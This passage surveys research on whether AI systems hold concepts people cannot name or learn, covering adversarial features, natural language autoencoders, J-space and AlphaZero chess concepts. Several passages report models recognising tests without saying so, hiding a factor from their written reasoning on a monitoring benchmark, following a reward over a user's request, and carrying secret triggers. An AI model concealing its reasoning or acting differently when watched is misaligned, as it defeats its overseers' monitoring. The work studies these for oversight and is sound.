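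These results show that a direction can track a variable closely without giving researchers control over it. They do not show that the model ignored the count, because it might have stored the same information elsewhere. Menon and colleagues then added a term to the autoencoder's training that rewarded causal effects, and this often produced directions that did change the output. Other training choices also had large effects. For the arithmetic language, the model's output remained valid in 99.9 per cent of cases with reconstructions from one version of the autoencoder, and in none with reconstructions from another version that scaled its inputs and outputs differently. A researcher who found an unreadable direction with the second version would have learned very little about the model.

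### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Image classifiers provide stronger candidates for real but unfamiliar distinctions, because researchers can show people the same images they give the network. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat while a person sees no difference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that such changes work because classifiers rely on faint patterns that help predict what is in a photograph.

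They defined these patterns mathematically. Suppose that f(x) measures how strongly a pattern is present in image x, and that the label y is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The pattern is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero even when someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

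Ilyas and colleagues tested whether classifiers could learn from non-robust features alone. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until an existing classifier labelled it "cat", and recorded "cat" as the correct answer. To a person, the resulting dataset looked mislabelled. The team then trained a new classifier on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from ten categories.

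The new classifier was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of one category received the label of the next, so anything a person could see in the image suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The classifier could have achieved this only by learning patterns that people had not noticed and that also occurred in untouched photographs. This is good evidence that machines have concepts outside ordinary human vocabulary.

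The patterns may be less widely useful than this suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. Some may therefore be useful only as shortcuts for sorting photographs into categories.

People are somewhat sensitive to the image changes that fool classifiers. *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people shown images that had fooled classifiers could guess the machine's answer better than chance, although many of the images were visibly strange. *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested much subtler changes. Participants saw two altered copies of a photograph, one of them altered to make a classifier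 more likely to answer "cat", and were asked which looked more like a cat. They chose that copy more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

The people in the experiment slightly preferred one image over the other, but they could not say what they were responding to or use it in their reasoning, so they were far from having a concept. Their preference still weakens the case that people can never perceive these patterns, and software that amplified the patterns might let people learn to recognise some of them. The evidence therefore supports the existence of unnamed concepts, some of which people may be able to learn only with tools, but it does not show that any of them are alien.

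### Images that only a network finds equivalent

Two mixtures of light can look identical to a person even though an instrument can tell them apart. Colour scientists call such mixtures metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They gave a network a natural image x and recorded its activation h(x) at one layer. Starting from random noise, they then adjusted a second image x′ to make

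‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

as small as possible. When this worked, the later layers received almost the same activation from both images, so the network gave them the same label.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the new images into 16 categories. People could usually recognise those made to match a network's early layers, but many made to match late layers looked like noise or meaningless texture. The same happened with networks trained on speech and with networks trained without labels.

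This is evidence of a mismatch, but in the opposite direction from the one Ilyas and colleagues found. The network has discarded the difference between a photograph of a dog and a patch of texture, which people can easily see. Whatever variable the network uses to recognise dogs also covers images that no person would call a dog, so a researcher who labelled it "dog" after looking only at photographs would be wrong about which images it covers. Describing the category exactly might require a concept that has no human name.

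There may also be no such concept to find. Images like these do not occur among ordinary photographs, so training gave the network no reason to treat them sensibly. Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually could not recognise them either, which suggests that each network had its own accidental blind spots. Training a network to resist small adversarial changes made its metamers easier for people to recognise. The experiment tested only whether people could recognise the images, not how well they would do after practice. It therefore shows that human labels can fit a network's categories badly, but it is only weak evidence for unnamed concepts and no evidence for alien ones.

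### Patient race in medical images

Doctors do not normally expect an X-ray to reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also did well on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

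The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and disease distribution and breast density each gave 0.61, all far below the networks. The networks could still predict race after the researchers removed either the fine detail or the broad shapes from an image, sometimes even when an expert could no longer recognise it as an X-ray.

The concept in this case, race, is familiar. Gichoya and colleagues could discover that networks can predict it only because they had patients' own reports of their race to use as labels. People did not know what evidence in the image the networks were using, as was also true when networks first predicted a patient's sex from photographs of the retina. The study trained networks specifically to predict race, so it does not show that a network trained to diagnose disease would use the same information.

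Some of the evidence that networks use to predict race from chest X-rays may be mundane. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays*, found that a network's predictions depend partly on how technicians take and process the image, including the contrast range and the field of view. Radiologists understand these settings, so this part of the signal belongs to the mildest grade of inaccessibility, in which a concept is known but not looked for.

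The rest could come from an unnamed anatomical pattern that radiologists could learn to see. But the networks succeeded with several kinds of scan and with quite different parts of the visual information, so they may be adding up many weak clues rather than detecting a single concept.

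## Measuring what is lost when internal states are put into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in English, so researchers don't have to label directions one at a time. A second network then tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and a score measures how much it recovers. If a model had concepts that human language could not express, the description would probably fail to capture them, which would lower the score. But a low score can have other causes, and people might not understand everything in an activation even if its score is high.

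### From an activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, building NLAs for several of the company's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser is a full copy of the model. It receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one of the prompt's words, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a new activation.

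Let h be the original activation, t the text that the verbaliser writes, and ĥ(t) the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. Training tries to make this quantity small:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(t)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression, which adjusts its weights to bring ĥ(t) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to accurate reconstructions.

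The objective doesn't require the description t to be readable or true. A copy of the model writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word, so the team first trained both parts on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read the text behind each activation and wrote these summaries as guesses about what a language model would be attending to at that point. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from this style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

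The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations to the same length first, so the score ignores differences in length.

Their NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between about 0.6 and 0.8. The two Haiku models had similar scores and Opus 4.6 had the lowest, which *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) puts at 0.61. Each NLA covers a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The three NLAs had different amounts of training, so the lower score for Opus 4.6 is not evidence that stronger models have more concepts that resist description. The Opus NLA also did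 best on four of five tests of whether an NLA's descriptions contained information the researchers knew should be there.

### A high score can miss what matters

In the bank's fraud network, the variable that nobody could read happened to account for most of the variance. A variable that determines the output can also account for very little of the variance. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, which vary independently around an average of zero. x tracks how formal the text is and has a variance of 19. y is 1 for half of all requests and −1 for the other half, so its variance is 1. The later layers don't use x, and they make the model refuse a request whenever y is 1.

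Now suppose that the description conveys x exactly but leaves out y. The reconstructor's best guess for y is its average, 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time. The total variance is 20, so

FVE = 1 − 1/20 = 0.95

The reconstruction recovers 95 per cent of the variance, but anyone reading the description could only guess whether the model would refuse. A description that conveyed y and left out x would score 1 − 19/20 = 0.05, yet it would predict every refusal. Later layers can give a small number a large weight, so a variable's share of the variance does not show how important it is. A more informative test would be to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and see how the model's output changes. Here y would always be 0 and the model would never refuse, so the loss would be obvious.

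The score also does not show why something is missing. If an NLA scores 0.7, the missing 30 per cent could include a concept that nobody has words for. But the verbaliser may also have left out a familiar concept, either because it hadn't learned to include it or because it reached the length limit of about 500 tokens. Or the reconstructor may have made poor use of a good description. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of NLA training. Gemma's own concepts did not change in that time, so the limits of language cannot explain the part of the loss that training removed. Sparse autoencoders have a similar limitation, because the size of the part of an activation they fail to reconstruct doesn't show what that part contains.

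A perfect score would not rule out alien concepts either. Suppose someone built an NLA for the bank's network and the verbaliser only listed the details of each transfer. The reconstructor contains the same early layers as the network, so it could compute the unreadable variable u from those details as the network does. The score could reach 1 even though readers of the description would not learn what u represents, or even that it exists.

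If people could extract from a description everything the reconstructor can, a score of 0.7 would mean that concepts beyond human understanding accounted for at most 30 per cent of the variance. This condition fails when a description quotes the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from real NLAs sometimes repeated whole sentences from the text, although the length limit prevents the verbaliser from copying a long text in full.

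Zhang and Turner trained NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and found signs that a description can score well largely by quoting a little of the text. A typical description has three paragraphs, the last of which quotes or describes the end of the text. They cite earlier work in which removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two made almost no difference. When they prepared an NLA using only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, it scored 0.67, while the standard version scored 0.70.

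The verbaliser's exact choice of words could also have encoded hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. These tests don't rule out the problem in the bank example, because a list of a transfer's details would still identify the transfer after translation.

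### Telling true descriptions from false ones

Training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from others. People who use it to monitor a model need something else, which is to know whether its claims are true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested both on an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. He used the reconstructor as a judge, scoring each candidate description c by how closely its reconstruction pointed in the same direction as the real activation:

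score = cos(ĥ(c), h)

This should favour the NLA, because the judge was trained alongside the verbaliser and its output can be compared with the true activation, which no human could interpret directly.

For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï had a judge compare the NLA's description with eight it had written for other conversations. The judge chose the right description in all 320 comparisons. He then had another language model rewrite each description to make one, two or four of its claims false while keeping the text fluent. In one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The judge now chose the original in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With one false claim, the figure was 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 47 to 73 per cent, so the judge may have been doing no better than chance.

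The angles between the activations help explain the failure. Changing one claim in a description increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees. Using a description of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. The judge was therefore more sensitive to how a description was worded than to whether one of its claims was true.

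An important weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï treats the NLA's original description as true, but NLAs make many false claims. If the original said "trademark" and the conversation was about patents, changing the word to "copyright" would replace one false claim with another, and the judge would have no reason to prefer either. The results may therefore make the NLA look worse than it is. They also come from one small model and concern only what the conversation contained, which a reader could check without an NLA. Claims about what the model is planning or has inferred, which matter most for safety, remain untested.

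Zhang and Turner found further evidence that an NLA can score well without being accurate. They prepared one NLA in the usual way and another on summaries that they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. After training, the second NLA scored 0.68, almost the same as the first, although a Claude model judged 99.3 per cent of its claims to be implausible. The share of the first NLA's claims that were plausible also fell, from 21 per cent before the main training to 7.6 per cent afterwards, even as its reconstructions improved. The NLA for Opus 4.6 scored lower but appears to be much more accurate, with 64 per cent of its claims about a text's theme and 24 per cent of its claims about details judged plausible.

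*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a philosophical account of the same problem. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model has decided to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If the second part were replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction. A high score shows that a description is sufficient to pick out an activation, which is a form of designation, but does not establish that its semantic interpretation is correct.

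### What inaccurate descriptions can still reveal

Descriptions with many false details can still point researchers towards something real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began, and even before "vodka", the one word in the prompt that might have suggested it. This led the team to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses, and giving more weight to themes that recur across several tokens than to single details.

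Researchers can also edit a description and test whether the change affects the model's output. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions included a reward for even numbers, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit did not mention odd numbers.

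Šekrst and Geld accept that these words refer to something that affects the output. They argue that the experiments do not show whether it is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, because any of these could respond to the same edit in the same way.

The uncertainty is greater when nobody can check the state by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested by reading descriptions of its internal state at 50 random points in each response. They counted a response if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its output. They also found such references in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate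 rose when they steered the model's activations towards awareness of testing, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

The model evidently tracks some difference between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formats would have produced the same results. The model might also be tracking a distinction that people have no word for, and the verbaliser, which has to write in English, may have substituted the nearest familiar idea.

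There is some evidence that verbalisers respond to the activation itself and don't simply guess from context. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations arithmetically, for example by subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman". No text had produced the resulting activation, so the verbaliser had no source text to quote. In four open models, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions named the word that completed the analogy, and almost none named the subtracted word. But all of these words were familiar, so the test does not show how a verbaliser would describe a concept that has no name.

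### Improving the descriptions

One way to reduce false claims is to penalise them during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check each description against the text and reward true claims. The descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training. When they did it only for a short period at the end, claims about the text became considerably more accurate, with little harm to most other results. However, the checking model can check only what it can recognise in the text, so this reward does not directly help with claims about the internal processes of the model being described, and it might discourage attempts to describe an unfamiliar concept.

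The verbaliser also received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions in the text. The extra layers helped when information was clearest early in the network. In one test, models were trained to keep a word secret, and the word was sometimes easier to recover from early layers. Another version could read the average of up to 256 activations at once, which would reduce the compute needed to examine long conversations but can dilute information that appears at only one position.

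More training does not reliably solve the problem. All the test results improved at first, but the descriptions later became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more, which is consistent with Zhang and Turner's findings.

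Denamganaï proposes changing the objective to reward the NLA for favouring a true description over a similar false one. To obtain these descriptions, he suggests adding a known direction to the model's activations while leaving the conversation unchanged. Anyone who can then tell whether the direction was added must be using information from the activations, since the text is identical.

The same design could help with a direction v that nobody can name. Researchers could add v to half of a set of activations, have an NLA describe them all, and ask people to sort the descriptions into two groups. If people learned to sort new examples correctly, the descriptions would convey something about v. If they failed, people might still be able to learn v another way, because the verbaliser may never have learned to describe it.

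### Content that a model is ready to say

A model may also hold information in a form that it cannot easily put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for representations that a model is ready to express. They used the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. If changing an activation slightly in one direction tended to make the word "France" more likely later, across texts about many subjects, the lens would associate that direction with "France".

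Gurnee and colleagues call the representations they found this way J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which a theory in neuroscience describes as the small part of the brain's activity that is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest goes on automatically. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, locate J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

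Anthropic reports that J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations and play no part in most of what a language model does. When researchers prevented Claude from using J-space, the model could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. These findings don't establish what percentage of the model's activity J-space accounts for, and that percentage would be a poor measure of its importance. J-space is a real case of the problem in the two-variable example, because a relatively small part of the activity has a large effect on some kinds of output.

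Much of what lies outside J-space supports fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts, so not all of it is alien. For example, a model can use grammatical number to choose between "waves" and "wave" without being any more likely to write the word "plural", but linguists have had words for grammatical number for centuries. Similarly, people can't report how they keep their balance, but scientists can study and describe the process.

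The lens may also miss familiar concepts because it averages over contexts. If a direction made "France" more likely in texts about wine and less likely in texts about football, the two effects could cancel out. A person might still easily understand the rule once someone pointed it out.

Experiments with NLAs provide more direct evidence that a model can hold familiar information it does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to judge the date of a piece of writing, or its author's age or native language. The model usually did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when it read the writing itself, so it had evidently picked up information that it failed to use in its answers. All three properties are easy for people to understand, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 identified two of them far more accurately from the writing alone.

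Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggest that a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name it, even if the trigger is as ordinary as the year in the prompt and researchers can detect it in the activations. Whether a model can express a concept is therefore separate from whether people can understand it. Pierucci and colleagues see the contrast between J-space and the rest of the model as a way to measure how much of the model's organisation is open to direct verbal access, which is a narrower question than how much of it people could learn.

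### Ordinary words in unfamiliar senses

Conversely, a model can use a familiar word in a way that a reader misunderstands. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding correct answers. This training does not specifically reward using words as people do. In 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in its written reasoning where their ordinary meanings made little sense.

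Training can push text away from ordinary English, as it did with the NLAs that produced garbled descriptions. The reconstructor could still extract information from those descriptions, so the strange wording was useful. It is less clear whether the odd words in a model's reasoning are useful too. They could have a stable meaning that the model relies on, or training could have reinforced them by chance.

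Researchers could test whether an odd word in a model's written reasoning has a function by replacing it with a neutral word, or with a plain statement of what it seems to mean, and letting the model continue. If the answer changed with the neutral word but not with the plain statement, the word would have a function and the researchers would have identified it correctly. If neither replacement changed the answer, the word probably had no role in it. That would not be surprising. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which models often gave the same answer after researchers cut the models' written reasoning short or introduced errors into it.

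Models also show little sign of readily inventing codes to conceal information. Denamganaï describes MonitorBench, a benchmark in which models had to hide a factor that influenced their answers. They mostly left the factor out of their reasoning rather than disguising it in other words.

If a word turned out to have a consistent new meaning, it would be easier to study than an unlabelled direction, because researchers could collect thousands of sentences that used it. People often learn slang and technical terms from examples. Machine-only synonyms, which are words that affect a model in similar ways but seem unrelated to people, may be harder to learn. In either case, the model may have attached an ordinary meaning to an unexpected word.

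## Teaching people a concept learned by a machine

People can learn a concept from examples as well as from a description. A chess coach may give a student a dozen positions that share a theme and let the student work out the idea. The same approach could work for a machine concept that nobody can put into words. If people learn to use a machine concept they previously lacked, then it was accessible to them even though it had no name.

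Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach four of the world's strongest chess players concepts learned by AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, so Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that players did not have. They published the journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

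### Extracting concepts from lines of play

Before AlphaZero moves, its search explores many continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared this chosen line with a worse line that the search had also explored. They reasoned that a good plan often increases something at each step, such as the activity of a player's pieces. A direction that represents this quantity should then have higher values along the chosen line than along the worse one.

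Let z⁺(t) be the network's activation t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) the activation at the same point in the worse line. The researchers looked for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small favours vectors that use only a few of them. In practice the chosen line has to win by some margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition. If the activations after one move were (4, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) in the worse one, the vector (1, 0, 0) would meet the condition, scoring 4 against 1.

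The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something. Schut and colleagues discarded pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also added worse lines that branched off later in the sequence, because each extra comparison rules out some vectors that fit by chance.

This method doesn't need labelled positions, but it can find a vector to fit almost any pair of lines. One of the layers the researchers studied has 16,384 entries, and a single position supplies far fewer inequalities than that. The researchers recognise that many of these vectors describe only the position they came from. The method also assumes that a concept is a single direction, so it could miss concepts that take another form.

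### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues focused on positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The differences between these versions must have developed late in training, when AlphaZero was already very strong.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, then the same number from grandmasters' games. For each set, they counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps select the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The board positions themselves covered nearly the same number of directions (728 and 730), so the higher counts for AlphaZero's games do not seem to be due merely to more varied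 boards. The count is a rough measure, since an extra direction need not correspond to a usable concept.

The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each concept. They first collected prototypes, which are positions where v satisfies the same inequalities for AlphaZero's chosen line. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing the latest one that agreed with the final version's best move on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest.

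A weak player improves after studying any strong player's moves, so as a control, the researchers separately trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they present, the student learned much less from these positions than from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played similar positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of ordinary training.

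This is good evidence that the prototypes have something useful in common, but weaker evidence that AlphaZero computes with v, because the student sees only positions chosen partly using v, not v itself. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), treats checking that a concept influences the model as a separate stage, after locating the concept and before translating it for people.

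For novelty, the researchers asked whether v was easier to build from directions found in AlphaZero's games or from those found in human games. If a₁, …, aₖ are the main directions from AlphaZero's games and h₁, …, hₖ are those from human games, the score is

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

where the weights β and γ are chosen to make each error as small as possible. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions k that they tried.

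The score measures what happens in people's games, which can differ from what people understand. Grandmasters understand long-term queen sacrifices but rarely play them, so a concept involving such sacrifices could look novel. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero's directions, because v was derived from positions in AlphaZero's games.

The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate vectors, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

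### Four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions, from the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players received the same set. Schut and colleagues wanted to try as many concepts as possible because they could not tell beforehand which ones people could learn.

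In the first phase, the players looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's chosen continuation. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
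|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The two puzzles that the journal article examines most closely show what the players found hard. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems to waste time, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. This lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and still stand better, even though those two pieces are normally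 worth less than a queen. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

In the other puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster could explain several purposes of the queen move but described the pawn advance as "not natural". The grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

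Every element of these plans has a name in chess. The players had trouble because the plans went against principles that usually serve them well, such as protecting the king and keeping valuable pieces. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as "superhuman knowledge". Pierucci and colleagues take the stricter view that a new combination of familiar ideas is not a new concept. On that view, some of what the grandmasters learned may not belong to M∖H.

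It is also unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The researchers suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, often by improving where the pieces stand, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also fitted a graph relating the new concepts to known ones, which linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing material. A player who improves on such puzzles has learned something useful from them, but neither the player nor the researchers know exactly what v means.

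### Other explanations for the improvement

The journal article describes no comparison group of players who studied something else between the two tests. Without one, it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may simply learn to look for quiet or strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think players this strong are less susceptible because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas. They also mention differences in puzzle difficulty and the risk that a player overthinks a position. The 2023 preprint discusses a case in which a player did not learn the concept.

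The grandmaster experiment lacked the control used with the student network. Researchers could add a similar one by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to random difficult positions instead of the prototypes, then giving everyone the same final puzzles. If the players who had studied the prototypes did better, practice and a general taste for surprising moves could not explain the difference. Researchers could also test each player on a concept that player had not studied, without recruiting more grandmasters.

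The gain is less certain than the reported standard error suggests. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. But the changes are whole numbers, and if each concept counts as one observation, any 13 changes that match the reported totals have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test counts only whether each score rose or fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time.

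Random variation could explain why five of the 13 concepts showed no gain, so they are not evidence of failure either. If the chance of solving a puzzle had risen from 25 to 47 per cent for every concept, the score would still have stayed the same or fallen for about 38 per cent of them, or five out of 13, because each concept was tested with only four puzzles before and four after.

The test is also indirect, because it measures whether a player finds AlphaZero's move. A strong player can sometimes find the move by calculation without grasping the concept, or grasp the concept and then miscalculate. A more direct test would show players new positions and ask them which ones fit v.

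### Features in photographs of the retina

People can also learn to make a machine's predictions without learning the machine's concept. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) reported a network that identified a patient's sex from a retinal photograph with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye specialists had not known this was possible, and they could not learn from the score what to look for.

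Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network to judge sex from retinal photographs, studied images highlighting what seemed to influence it, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again on another. For example, male eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker region around the optic disc. The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at judging sex from the photographs before the training and did significantly better afterwards.

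Viewers can read almost any explanation into highlighted images, and checking each hypothesis on new photographs guards against this. The checks also give doctors something they can measure without the network. The five differences are described in familiar terms, so if the network relies on them, this part of its method falls under the milder grades of inaccessibility.

The study does not show that the network relies on these features. They are real differences between the sexes, and a network could reach the same answers without using them. Cases where the network is wrong would be more informative. If the specialists had learned the network's concept, they should tend to make the same mistakes as the network, such as calling a particular female eye male. Their mistakes should have little in common with the network's if they had learned a different way to do the task.

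### Adding a word to a model's vocabulary

People can learn some concepts by looking at chess puzzles or photographs. Language models allow another approach because they can answer questions about words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave a model a new word for a concept and then asked it what the word meant.

A language model has an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, which is the initial list of numbers that the layers then revise. The researchers added one token with its own embedding e and froze every other number in the model. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. To teach it a word for one-sentence answers, they took ordinary questions, added a request for an answer of the new kind, and supplied a one-sentence answer y⁺ alongside one of the model's usual long answers y⁻. Training adjusted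 only e to make

average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

as small as possible, where x is the question with its request. The loss L falls when the model becomes more likely to give y⁺, both in itself and relative to y⁻. Because nothing else can change, the new embedding has to work through whatever the model already does with words.

They trained words for seven simple concepts, including long answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers, with 2,100 examples for each. On 100 new questions, they measured how far a word moved the model from its default behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples:

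share of gap closed = (result − default) / (target − default)

The new words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average. The word for long answers did worst, at 36 per cent.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to describe each word, although its training had included no descriptions. For the wrong-answer word, one reply included the phrase "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Such replies could be guesses, so the researchers tested them with plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in a request with the model's description of it. If the description is good, the model should behave as it did with the word. A stronger model turned Gemma's replies to 12 questions into a longer description of each word. These descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 25 per cent for Gemma's first suggested synonyms.

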